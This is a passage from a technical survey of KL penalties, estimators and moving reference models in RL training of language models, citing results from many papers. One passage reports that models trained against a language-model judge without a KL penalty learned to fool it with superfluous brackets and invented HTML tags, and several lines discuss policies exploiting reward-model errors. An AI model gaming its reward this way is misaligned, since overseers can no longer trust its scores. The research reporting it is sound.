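Raising the baseline does the opposite. CoRPO, one of the methods Decugis and colleagues analyse, keeps the baseline at or above a minimum acceptable reward so that failures never receive a positive advantage. If the minimum is 0.5 and a group averages 0.25, the baseline rises to 0.5 and every advantage falls by 0.25. On stored data, this pushes the model away from the policy that generated the answers.

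### How code can cancel the penalty

A program can't add up the KL divergence over all possible answers, so it estimates the divergence from the answers it has sampled. There are three common estimators, usually called K1, K2 and K3. With w = π_ref(y)/π(y) for a sampled token or answer, they are

K1 = −log w, K2 = ½ (log w)², and K3 = w − 1 − log w.

K1 and K3 both give the right value on average, and K3 is usually less noisy. But Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that a good estimate of the penalty's size can have the wrong gradient. Changing the parameters changes both the estimate for each sample and which samples the model produces. Automatically differentiating the estimate as part of the loss accounts only for the first effect.

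The gradient of K1 is ∇ log π(y), because the reference probability is a constant. This gradient averages to zero over fresh samples for the same reason that a baseline has no average effect. The penalty therefore contributes only noise, even though the logged KL value looks sensible throughout the run.

A program can instead subtract the estimate from the reward, so that it acts as part of the advantage. The table shows the average gradient with respect to the first token's logit when the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the reference model gives them 0.5 each. The exact gradient of the KL divergence is 0.097. Training moves against it, so a positive number pulls the policy back towards the reference model:

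| Estimator | In the loss | In the reward |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0 | 0.097 |
| K2 | 0.097 | −0.002 |
| K3 | 0.100 | −0.003 |

K1 is correct in the reward and useless in the loss, while K2 is the reverse. K3 in the reward pushes the policy slightly away from the reference model. K3 in the loss, which GRPO uses, gives nearly the right number here, but it is really the gradient of the swapped divergence. Tang and Munos show that it leads to a different best policy,

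π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with equal rewards still keep their proportions, but the floor under wrong answers is much higher. For the model that starts with 40% wrong answers, the final shares are:

| β | KL penalty as intended | K3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 0.003% | 3.8% |
| 0.04 | about 1 in 100 billion | 1.6% |

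These figures treat each answer as a single token. For longer answers, GRPO applies K3 token by token and ignores how an early token affects the divergence of later ones. Tang and Munos show that the result is not the gradient of any divergence between whole answers.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested K1 and K3 in both the reward and the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on fresh answers to math problems, with β from 0.05 to 1. K1 in the loss made training unstable at some values of β, probably because of the added noise. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every value. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, but K1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage over K3 in the loss was 6% on math and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for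 Llama.

The same pattern appeared when Qwen3-4B trained on the Countdown puzzle with answers from a policy up to 20 updates old, although none of the four versions gives the exact gradient for old answers. With β at only 0.005, training was stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but unstable with K1 in the loss, K3 in the reward, or no KL penalty. Even a weak anchor can therefore prevent collapse, depending on which estimator is used and whether it is placed in the reward or the loss.

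Several corrections make the loss version exact for each token. The simplest multiplies K1 by π(y) divided by a frozen copy of itself, and treats K1 as a constant. The ratio always equals 1, so the value doesn't change, but differentiating it produces the missing part of the gradient. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, call this K4 and correct K3 with the same ratio. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of K3 with the gradient of K2. For answers from an older policy, the estimate also needs an importance ratio, as *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains.

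Another way to reduce the noise is to use more than the sampled token. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position, which gives an unbiased gradient but takes a lot of memory. Zhang and Ba compute it exactly for the 32 most likely tokens and estimate the rest from one extra sample. In their tests with Qwen2.5-3B on seven search benchmarks, the average score was 34.8% with K3, 36.4% with their method using the ordinary divergence, and 42.3% with their method using the swapped one. Adding an entropy bonus raised the ordinary version to 42.5%, so much of the difference between the two directions seems to come from how much variety they preserve. All these runs used a slowly updated average of the policy as the reference model, rather than a fixed copy.

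Zhang and Ba disagree with Shah and colleagues about where the penalty belongs. They argue that putting it in the reward penalizes each token for every later departure from the reference model, which doesn't help when answers are long and the checker is reliable. On the search benchmarks, a method with the penalty in the reward scored 10.6%, compared with 31.2% for GRPO. But that result comes from one method on one kind of task, while Shah and colleagues changed only the estimator and its position. Their math answers were at most 1,024 tokens long, so the best place for the penalty may depend on answer length.

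## When does a fixed reference model fail to protect the policy?

A KL penalty towards a fixed model determines which policy training should end at, but it has much less control over the policies training passes through first. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which the best policy under the penalty is nearly perfect, yet along the way training reduces the probability of the best answer almost to zero. They propose penalising distance from a recent copy of the policy instead, and replacing that copy at intervals, but the penalty then no longer keeps the model close to where it started.

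### Counting samples until a best answer appears

If a model gives a best answer to a question with probability p, it needs 1/p samples on average to produce one. The coverage measure C that Huang and colleagues use is the average of 1/p over all questions, so lower values are better. Hard questions dominate this average. A model that solves one question in half its attempts and another in 1% of them has a C of (2 + 100)/2 = 51, although its average success rate is about 25%.

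C also limits how well a model can do without any training. In best-of-N sampling, the untrained model writes N answers and a checker keeps the highest-scoring one. The probability of missing the best answer is at most C/N. For a single question with p = 1/6, 26 samples are enough for a failure rate below 1%. Huang and colleagues ask which training algorithms are similarly efficient, meaning the samples and gradient steps they need grow only moderately with the starting model's C.

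### A slightly worse answer takes over

The simulation has one question and 102 possible answers, each with its own logit. The best answer has a reward of 1 and starts with a probability of 6.25%. A second answer has a reward of 0.8 and starts at 33.3%. The other 100 answers have a reward of 0. The KL penalty has a strength β of about 0.042, close to the 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. The best policy under this penalty has an average reward of 0.991.

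REINFORCE with exact gradients changes each answer's logit in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. (The penalty has no effect on the first step, because the policy still equals the reference model.) The average reward is 0.329 at the start. The push on the best answer is therefore 0.0625 × 0.671 ≈ 0.042, and the push on the rival is 0.333 × 0.471 ≈ 0.157. The rival's logit rises almost four times as fast, simply because the model produces the rival more often. With a step size of 1, as in the simulation, the first ten steps work out as follows:

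| Step | Best answer | Rival | Worthless answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% | 33.3% | 60.4% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 6.16% | 36.9% | 57.0% | 0.36 |
| 5 | 5.3% | 52.8% | 41.9% | 0.48 |
| 10 | 3.7% | 70.3% | 26.0% | 0.60 |

The reward nearly doubles while the best answer loses about 40% of its probability. Once the worthless answers have almost no probability left, the best answer has to overtake the rival, and the gradient driving this is proportional to the product of their probabilities. The rarer the best answer has become, the longer this takes. In the simulation, the reward plateaued for a long time and first reached 0.99 at step 7,364.

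The theorem uses a harsher version of the same example. The best answer starts at 1/6, so C is 6, and the rival starts at 1/3 with a reward of 1 − 3ε. Here ε is the accuracy required, meaning how close the average reward must come to the maximum and then stay. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any penalty strength and any step size up to 0.2, a run that meets this standard must first pass through a policy whose C is between

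exp(1/(4√ε)) / 7 and 3 exp(1/(4√ε)).

The average reward rises at every step of this decline. The number of steps needed to recover grows exponentially in 1/√ε as well. Putting numbers into the bounds shows how much depends on ε:

| Required accuracy ε | Reward of the rival | C at the low point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | between 1.7 and 37 |
| 0.001 | 0.997 | between about 390 and 8,100 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9997 | between about 10 billion and 216 billion |

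At an accuracy of 1%, the theorem does not guarantee any loss, because the lower bound is below the starting value of 6. The loss is large only when the rival is almost as good as the best answer and the standard is strict enough for the difference between them to matter.

### Why the penalty acts too late

A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model also limits how good the final policy can be. In the theorem's example, reaching accuracy ε requires a penalty weight β of at most about 2.2ε. A penalty that weak does little to prevent a large fall in the best answer's probability.

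If the best answer in the simulated example becomes a hundred times less likely than in the reference model, the penalty adds β log 100 ≈ 0.19 to its reward, which nearly doubles its lead of 0.2 over the rival. But the gradient on its logit is also multiplied by its probability, which is now a hundred times smaller. The penalty corrects the relative value of the two answers, but the model produces the better one too rarely for the correction to have much effect.

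Huang and colleagues connect this to a general inequality for policy gradients. The gap between the current reward and the best possible reward is at most a constant times the gradient's size times the largest ratio of the best policy's probabilities to the current policy's. When that ratio is huge, the gradient can be almost zero while the reward is still far from its maximum. Training with a fixed reference model can therefore take an extremely long time to reach the optimum, even though that optimum is good.

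The best answer loses probability here because training rewards the rival more often, not because of penalties on bad samples. The proof uses exact gradients, so the baseline cancels, and a baseline of 0 would give the same update without penalising any answer. Even with the average reward as the baseline, the best answer and the rival both have positive advantages throughout the ten steps in the table. Earlier results on lost answers, such as the work by Chung and colleagues on baselines, depended on random sampling, which this example removes. The example also gives every answer its own parameter, so similar gradients can't be responsible either.

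### How far the example applies to language models

With right-or-wrong rewards, this can't happen on a single question. All correct answers earn the same reward, so the average reward is the probability of answering correctly, and coverage improves whenever that average rises. The theorem applies most directly to graded rewards, such as partial credit or reward-model scores, where a common, decent answer can compete with a rare, excellent one.

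Something similar could still happen with a right-or-wrong checker if the model chooses a method early in its answer. Suppose a quick method succeeds 80% of the time and a careful one always succeeds, but the model rarely uses the careful one. If those success rates stayed fixed, they would act like the rewards of 0.8 and 1, and training would at first make the careful method rarer. C would not show this, because it counts correct answers from both methods.

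Other simplifications could make the problem better or worse. The theorem assumes plain gradient ascent with a fixed step size. Most training programs instead use Adam, which can enlarge small, consistent gradients and might shorten the plateau. However, real batches are small, so most of them will miss a best answer with a probability of one in a thousand. In a language model, updates for other questions also change that answer's probability. Huang and colleagues expect the problem to persist in these conditions because their example is so simple, but they simulate only that small example. The example shows that a KL penalty offers no general protection, but it doesn't show how often language models lose good answers this way.

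### Moving the anchor in stages

A strong penalty would keep the best answer from becoming rare, but with a fixed reference it would also stop the model from improving much. Approximate Policy Mirror Descent (APMD), the scheme that Huang and colleagues propose, gets around this by repeating a small, strongly penalised improvement:

1. Store the current policy as the new reference model.
2. Train for a while on the reward minus a strong KL penalty towards that reference.
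3. Return to the first step, starting from the policy this produced.

With β = 1 and a fixed reference, training the earlier model, which is wrong 40% of the time, would stop at 80% correct. With resets, each complete round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, about 2.7, so accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, 92% and 97% in the first three rounds. After ten rounds, 0.003% of answers are wrong, the same as with a fixed reference and β = 0.1.

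Solving n rounds exactly at strength β leads to the same policy as solving once against a fixed reference at strength β/n. Each exact round raises the probability of the best answers, so coverage never gets worse along the way. In the simulated example, solving the first round exactly would raise the best answer's probability from 6.25% to 10.0%, whereas ordinary REINFORCE immediately lowers it.

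Real training solves each round only approximately, and the errors build up. The main theorem allows for this. If the KL divergence between each round's result and its exact solution is at most

1 / (64 C T² log(eT)),

where T is the number of rounds and C describes the starting model, the final reward is within β log(2C)/T of the maximum. For most questions, every intermediate policy also produces a best answer at least half as often as the starting model did. With C = 6 and β = 1, reaching an accuracy of 0.01 takes 249 rounds, and the permitted error per round is about six billionths. That is far stricter than any real training program could check.

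In the simulation, APMD worked under much less strict conditions. It used a penalty 30 times as strong as the fixed one and took approximate gradient steps in each round. It reached a reward of 0.99 after 2,911 steps with a reset every 100 steps, and after 520 steps with a reset every 10. REINFORCE with the fixed reference took 7,364 steps.

Resetting the reference to the current policy at every step would make the KL penalty useless, because the exact gradient of the KL divergence is zero when the policy equals its reference. The theory of Huang and colleagues therefore favours solving each round more fully than the usual one to four steps allow. A program could sample new answers at every step, which would make importance ratios unnecessary, and still benefit from keeping the policy close to a recent reference.

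Several algorithms of this kind have complete, proven guarantees. For a version of PPO with resets and no clipping, the number of gradient steps grows roughly as C/ε³ instead of exponentially. The guarantees apply to a softmax over fixed features, with a reward that is linear in the same features. The analysis is of whole answers as single units, so it doesn't account for the very large probability ratios that can arise over thousands of tokens.

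### Resets and averages in training runs

Reference resets were in use before this theory. ProRL, a 2025 recipe for unusually long training runs, resets the reference model when the reward stops improving. Huang and colleagues recount that ProRL's developers observed that the KL term could come to dominate the loss and slow the policy's updates.

If that were the whole explanation, a weaker penalty should work just as well. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. It labelled the data used to train a smaller reward model, which supplied the rewards during training, and it also judged the final summaries. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model preferred to the reference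 summaries:

| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
| GRPO, reference resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |
| DPO, fixed reference | 45.9 | 68.0 | 48.5 | 71.6 |
| DPO, reference resets | 45.5 | 66.6 | 49.7 | 73.4 |

Resets helped GRPO considerably in three of the four cases. For Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues also tried a range of weaker fixed penalties, and none matched the resets. Since the two approaches have the same optimum in theory, the difference must come from the path training takes, as the APMD analysis would predict.

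Ackermann and colleagues explain the path differently, though. The smaller reward model is only an approximation, and a policy can exploit its mistakes. After each reset, the gradient became large and the reward rose quickly. When the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's new outputs. They argue that continuing past this plateau moves the policy into a "flat" region, where small parameter changes hardly affect the reward, and that rewards there are more trustworthy. Resets barely changed DPO's results, and they suggest this is because DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. They didn't measure coverage, so the experiment supports resets but doesn't show that lost coverage was the problem. Resets also need many more gradient steps, which could account for part of the improvement.

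Resets had no consistent advantage on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. They scored 17.4% against 16.9% for a fixed penalty with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, but 27.1% against 27.6% with the 1.5-billion model and 49.2% against 52.8% with the 3-billion model. Penalising large gradients directly, without a reference model, did better than either method at every size and reached 59.2% with the largest model.

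A reference can also move gradually. Zhang and Ba store a running average of the policy's parameters and update it with

θ_ref ← 0.99 θ_ref + 0.01 θ,

where θ stands for the current parameters. In their search experiments the best setting applied this rule every ten training steps, so a given version of the policy loses half its weight in the average after about 690 steps.

Their analysis of small parameter changes shows how this differs from a fixed anchor. Suppose the reward gradient keeps pointing in one direction, and let s be the product of the step size, the penalty strength and the sensitivity of the model's outputs in that direction. With a fixed reference, the policy stops once the penalty balances the reward gradient. If the reference is an average that moves a fraction a of the way towards the policy at each step, the policy keeps moving indefinitely, at a/(a + s) of its unpenalised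 speed. With a at 0.01 and s at 0.04, it moves at 20% of that speed. If s is too large, the policy oscillates around its reference or becomes unstable.

On the seven search benchmarks, changing GRPO's anchor to a moving average raised the average score of Qwen2.5-3B from 31.2% to 34.8%. For a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, Zhang and Ba report that the moving average improved results on every math benchmark and raised pass@16 as well as pass@1. The pass@16 gain suggests that it also preserved coverage better than GRPO did. With their full method, which also computes the KL penalty differently, average pass@1 on six math benchmarks rose from 50.3% to 52.8%. They found that some KL penalty was still necessary, since training all the parameters without one led to collapse.

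### What a moving anchor no longer protects

People often add a KL penalty to preserve abilities that the reward doesn't measure, such as writing clearly or answering in the user's language. A moving reference protects these abilities less and less. Suppose training halves the probability of some useful behaviour in each of ten rounds. With the original model as the reference, the log-ratio in the penalty grows to log 1,024 ≈ 6.9. If the reference is reset to the current model after every round, the log-ratio never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.7, because each new reference already includes the earlier losses.

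The guarantee for APMD protects only answers that earn the highest reward, so a behaviour that the reward ignores can disappear without violating it. The exact solution of each round keeps the proportions between equally rewarded answers, as a fixed KL penalty does. But real rounds are inexact, and any change in those proportions carries over into the target for the next round.

Faulty rewards create the same difficulty. Ten exact rounds multiply the odds of an answer that exploits the reward as much as the odds of a good one. A fixed penalty at the original strength would have limited both. One compromise would be to keep a second, weak penalty for moving away from the starting model, though this would bring back some of the limit on improvement that resets remove.

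### What published training recipes do

Published recipes differ widely in how they treat the reference model. Huang and colleagues list DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two open recipes for reasoning models, among those that drop the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues add GLM-4.5 and the OLMo models. They say developers drop the penalty because it slows training and may not improve the result, and because developers want reasoning models to be free to move far from their starting point.

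Other recipes keep an anchor. *Tulu 3* uses a fixed reference. *DeepSeekMath* replaces its reference whenever it retrains the reward model, while ProRL and DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's 2025 reasoning model, reset theirs periodically. *DeepSeek-V3.2* still includes a KL penalty, with a corrected estimator. Moonshot AI's Kimi models keep a form of this penalty for stability.

Whether dropping the penalty is safe seems to depend on the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with two kinds of reward. When a program checked answers and format, the KL penalty reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% and the larger model's only from 72.9% to 72.4%. When a language model judged the answers, the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9% without the penalty and reached 55.5% with it. Without the penalty, models learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and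 invented HTML tags. These results support the common practice of dropping the penalty for math but keeping it when the reward is easy to exploit.

Recipes without a KL penalty usually still clip importance ratios. In the theory of Huang and colleagues, clipping limits the noise from answers whose probability has changed a lot, while the KL penalty acts as a moving anchor by keeping each round's target close to the current policy. They leave open whether clipping alone can preserve coverage.

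Kimi's training objective has no separate KL term, but it contains an anchor all the same. For each sampled answer, training minimises the square of

r − r̄ − β log( π(y) / π_old(y) ),

where r̄ is the average reward for the question and π_old is the policy that wrote the answer. Yao and colleagues show that this has the same gradient, up to scale, as ordinary REINFORCE plus a penalty on the squared log-ratio. The expression above acts as the advantage, so the penalty on a stale wrong answer switches itself off without DeepSeek's masking rule, much as it does with the KL-adjusted reward that Cao and colleagues analysed.

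Take the group with two correct and six wrong answers, where the raw advantages are +0.75 and −0.25, and let β be 0.1. The push on a wrong answer reaches zero when its log-ratio is −2.5, which means that its probability has fallen to about 8% of its old value. A correct answer could become about 1,800 times as likely before its push vanished. (That is possible for a long text, since the probability of any exact text starts out tiny.)

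Kimi K1.5 and Kimi K2 update π_old during training, so Huang and colleagues classify the Kimi method as a form of APMD. They prove that a close variant preserves coverage under the same simplified conditions as before. The average reward only approximates the baseline that would make the objective exact, and the error pulls the policy towards π_old. A stronger penalty keeps this error small but requires more rounds, so the bound on the number of steps grows as 1/ε^3.5 instead of 1/ε³. Some related methods, including A*-PO and SPO, use a similar squared objective but keep the original model as the reference.

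The anchor did not entirely remove the need to limit negative samples. As Yao and colleagues note, Moonshot reports discarding some negative samples for Kimi-Researcher, a search agent, because they increase the risk of entropy collapse.

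## Can an anchor protect plausible alternatives without holding the whole distribution?

Training can protect plausible alternatives more selectively than an ordinary KL penalty does. The best-supported way is to keep training on correct answers that the reference model generated before reinforcement learning began. Anchored Policy Optimization (APO) instead protects tokens that are plausible under the reference model. It scored higher on average than GRPO with or without a KL penalty, but its update does little to preserve more than one alternative.

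### What a KL penalty costs

A KL penalty depends on how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, regardless of whether the change is an improvement. If the reference model gives 408 and 398 equal probabilities, the penalty is the same whether the policy becomes confident in the right product or equally confident in the wrong one.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the swapped KL divergence, which most of the papers below call forward KL, into three parts:

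KL(π_ref ‖ π) = KL(q ‖ Z) + q KL(π_ref⁺ ‖ π⁺) + (1 − q) KL(π_ref⁻ ‖ π⁻).

Here q is the reference model's chance of a correct answer and Z is the policy's, and the plus and minus signs mark the distributions among correct and wrong answers. The first part penalises any change in the success rate, including a rise. The second penalises changes in the mix of correct answers, and is the only part that protects alternative solutions. The third penalises changes in the mix of wrong answers. For example, the model solves a problem by long multiplication in 45% of attempts and by rounding in 15%. If training raises its success rate to 95% and keeps both mixes unchanged, the divergence is 0.56, all of it from the first part.

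In *Anchored Policy Optimization* (February 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues trained three models on math problems for 240 steps with GRPO, with and without a KL penalty of strength 0.01. The penalty lowered average pass@1 by 4.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 4.9 for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.1 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It raised pass@k by 2 to 3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but lowered it by 1.5 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

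This loss probably arose because the penalty slowed learning and 240 steps were too few to catch up. The best policy under the penalty can't explain it, because at a strength of 0.01, in either direction, that policy would answer any question that the reference model solves with a reasonable probability correctly at least 99% of the time.

How much an anchor hinders learning also varies with the task. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries. An ordinary KL penalty of strength 0.01 raised its accuracy from 58.5% to 60.0%. At strengths above 0.02, the model learned no better than with DAPO, which has no KL penalty.

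### Eight protected tokens

APO changes only the updates for wrong answers. At each position in a wrong answer, the protected set S consists of the eight most likely tokens under the reference model, minus the one that the update is penalising. Without this exclusion, the method would push the same token's probability both up and down.

It then replaces the importance ratio ρ with

1.05 ρ − 0.1 P(S) / P_ref(S),

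where P(S) is the total probability that the policy gives to the protected set and P_ref(S) is the total that the reference model gives it. The advantage is negative, so training tries to make this quantity smaller. It can do so by lowering the penalised token's probability (the push) or by raising the protected set's total (the pull). PPO's clipping applies to the whole expression. The policy may become as confident as it likes in a correct answer, because no term opposes this.

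The table gives averages over five math benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Here k is 256 for the small competitions and 16 for the two larger benchmarks:

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.70 | 76.95 |
| GRPO | 48.68 | 76.56 |
| Heavier weight on wrong answers | 48.58 | 77.40 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 44.53 | 75.07 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on wrong answers only | 46.79 | 75.05 |
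| APO without the pull | 48.86 | 76.26 |
| APO | 50.67 | 78.07 |

Wang and colleagues used the fifth row to separate when a penalty applies from what it protects. Restricting the KL penalty to wrong answers recovered about half of the lost accuracy, but accuracy stayed below that of plain GRPO. They conclude that matching the reference distribution is itself the problem. The evidence is limited because they report only one strength of the KL penalty, but tried nine settings of APO. They compared those settings on the same five benchmarks that supply the main scores, and the default had the highest pass@1.

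The gains over GRPO also depend heavily on small tests. One extra problem solved on the 2024 AIME and one on AMC 2023, which has 40 problems, account for 1.2 of the 1.5 points gained in pass@k. AMC 2023 alone accounts for 1.2 of the 2.0 points gained in pass@1.

Removing the pull lowered pass@1 from 50.67 to 48.86, which is why Wang and colleagues call unanchored penalties "destructive". But 48.86 is slightly above GRPO's score, so the unanchored version did no visible harm to accuracy, and its pass@k was only 0.3 points lower. Accuracy also didn't rise steadily as the pull got stronger. Pass@1 was 50.40, 50.16, 49.54 and 50.67 at strengths of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1. A pull a tenth as strong as the default therefore did almost as well, and differences of about a point may be noise.

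On the other two models, APO again had the best average pass@1 and pass@k among the trained versions. Its pass@1 was higher than GRPO's by 0.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.4 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The Llama model's pass@k was 55.11 before training, 43.82 after GRPO, 46.95 with the KL penalty and 47.11 with APO. APO thus kept about as much coverage as the KL penalty without the penalty's loss of accuracy, but it still lost most of the coverage that GRPO lost.

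### Where the pull sends probability

The pull raises the total probability of the protected set, so its effect on each logit follows from the softmax. Apart from a common factor, the logit of a token k changes by

p(k) (1 − P(S)) if k is in the set, and by −p(k) P(S) if it is not.

Each protected token's logit rises in proportion to the token's current probability, so a token with a probability of 0.3 gets 30 times the increase of one with 0.01. The reference model's preferences among the protected tokens have no influence, because they cancel in the total. A policy can also fully satisfy the objective by giving all its probability to a single protected token.

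The eight tokens usually hold nearly all the probability. Wang and colleagues themselves assume more than 95%. If they hold all of it, the protected set's total is simply 1 − p(s), where s is the penalised token, so raising one is the same as lowering the other. The pull is then just a second push. Compared with an ordinary penalty, the first update has a weight of

1.05 + 0.1 p(s) / (1 − p_ref(s)).

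| Reference probability of the penalised token | Policy probability | Weight of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.06 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 10.95 |

Recovery matters most in the third row, where the policy has come to assign a probability near 1 to a token that the reference model considered less likely. APO increases the penalty there by only 30%. The largest increase is in the last row, where both models assign the token a probability near 1. A normal penalty hardly affects such tokens, which include ordinary words and correct steps within a wrong solution.

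This offers a simpler explanation for one of the paper's findings. On the Minerva math benchmark, the Llama model's entropy was 0.485 with APO and 0.405 with GRPO, and the average probability of its top token was 0.849 with APO and 0.878 with GRPO. Wang and colleagues interpret these differences as the recovery of valid alternatives, but heavier penalties on near-certain tokens would also raise entropy, whether or not the alternatives were valid.

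Clipping limits the extra weight, but it can also stop the penalties on a wrong token while that token is still likely. With the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, the gradient on a fresh sample vanishes once the protected set has more than 2.5 times its reference probability. If the reference model gave a wrong token a probability of 90%, the penalties would stop when that token fell to 75%, and only rewards for other answers could push it lower.

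The pull acts as a second push, so it can also cause squeezing. In the earlier four-token example, penalising the least likely token would still lower the second and third, even though APO protects both.

The pull also can't restore a token that has almost disappeared. Suppose the reference model gives a valid token a probability of 30%, but the policy now gives it 0.001%. With a reference total of 0.4 for the set, the pull raises that token's logit by at most 0.0000025 per unit of step size. A forward KL penalty with the same strength of 0.1 would raise it by 0.03, about 12,000 times as much, because its pull is proportional to the gap between the two models' probabilities. Wang and colleagues point out that their pull persists while the set's total is below 1. The pull on the total does persist, but it doesn't help a token with a negligible share of that total.

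### Does the most likely token miss valid paths?

The choice of eight tokens is based on a test with 1,000 MATH problems. Wang and colleagues fed written solutions to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured how often the solution's next token was among the model's most likely tokens. It was the top token 83.84% of the time and among the top eight 97.47% of the time. The researchers infer that collapsing onto the top token would eliminate about 16% of valid reasoning paths.

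The test doesn't support this, because each written solution is only one way to word an answer. If the solution continues with "thus" where the model gives "so" a higher probability, the test counts a miss, although both are valid.

The miss rate per token also doesn't give the share of lost paths, because misses add up over a solution. If misses were independent, a written solution of 100 tokens would follow the model's top choice at every token about once in 45 million cases, and would stay within the top eight only 8% of the time. On this reading, the protected set would exclude most valid solutions. A better test would start from the less likely tokens and measure how often the model still reaches a correct answer, as Yeo and colleagues did for uncertain stretches of text.

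### Replaying the reference model's answers

Forward KL is called "mass-covering" because it heavily penalises the policy for dropping alternatives. A simple way to apply it is to sample answers from the reference model before training begins, then keep training the policy to imitate them.

Li and colleagues combined forward KL with GRPO by dividing the questions into two sets. The initial model tried each question eight times. Questions it nearly always solved went into a rehearsal set, on which the policy trained to stay close to the initial model's correct answers. On the remaining questions, the policy trained on the reward without any KL penalty. A second version replaced forward KL with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two.

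They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on database queries from a dataset called Bird, then tested it on Bird, on a second query dataset called Spider, and on six math benchmarks:

| Method | Bird, single answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Math, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
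| Rehearsal with forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Rehearsal with JS divergence | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, forward KL and the ordinary penalty did about equally well. Rehearsal helped most on tasks outside the training data, where the ordinary penalty gave no protection. But rehearsal also divides the questions and drops the penalty on hard ones, so the direction of the divergence may not explain the whole difference.

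In Li and colleagues' experiments on Bird, rehearsing more questions raised pass@16 but lowered single-answer accuracy. When they used every question for both rehearsal and reward, pass@16 rose to 76.6, above the original model, but single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4, below GRPO. When they rehearsed only the 8% of questions that the model had solved in all eight attempts, pass@16 was 73.5 and single-answer accuracy was 61.4.

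Correctness-conditioned KL (CoKL), the method that accompanies the three-part formula, keeps only the part for the mix of correct answers. Its best policy solves every question and still uses long multiplication three times as often as rounding. The update raises the probability of correct answers sampled from the reference model and lowers the probability of correct answers sampled from the current policy, with equal total weight on each group. By design, it therefore makes some correct answers less likely when the policy overuses them.

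The experiments trained Qwen3 models on math and then on general chat. On the scale used, 100 means that a model kept all of its math ability and 0 means that it forgot as much as it would without a penalty. For the models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the ordinary KL penalty scored 68, 26 and −340. Forward KL scored 71, 73 and 45, and CoKL scored 72, 75 and 46. (The negative score means more forgetting than with no penalty, and the scale exaggerates differences when there was little to forget.)

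Most of the retention therefore came with the change to forward KL. Protecting only correct answers mainly helped the models learn the new task, raising chat scores 2 to 8 points above those under full forward KL. The protection depends heavily on replaying the reference model's correct answers. Removing the term for those answers cut the 1.7-billion-parameter model's math score from 75 to 4.

Trying to cover the whole distribution can also be harmful. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a toy model that chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it can't match the target distribution exactly. With a weak ordinary KL penalty, 99.6% of its outputs were valid, but they covered few of the possibilities. Only 43% were valid in the version with the best forward KL, though they covered far more. In math training with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*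 found that ordinary KL worked better than forward KL, probably because forward KL kept entropy too high.

Forward KL also requires samples from the distribution it protects. These are easy to draw from the reference model, but not from an ideal policy that favours correct answers. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) therefore approximates that policy within each group of sampled answers.

Penalizing JS divergence doesn't guarantee stability either. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, GRPO runs with a JS penalty eventually collapsed in both the Qwen and Phi model families, as did runs with a KL penalty. The paper proves that with JS, as with KL, a strategy with a large enough lead in reward can take over despite the penalty.

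### Imitating unlikely answers

*SPS* (April 2026) is meant to undo squeezing after it has happened. It alternates GRPO with short stages in which the policy is trained to imitate its own recent answers, favoring the least likely ones. Most of these answers are wrong, and correct ones are added only when there are too few wrong ones. The imitation stage therefore partly reverses earlier penalties.

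The authors trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on three amounts of data. Averaging their results over five competitions gives:

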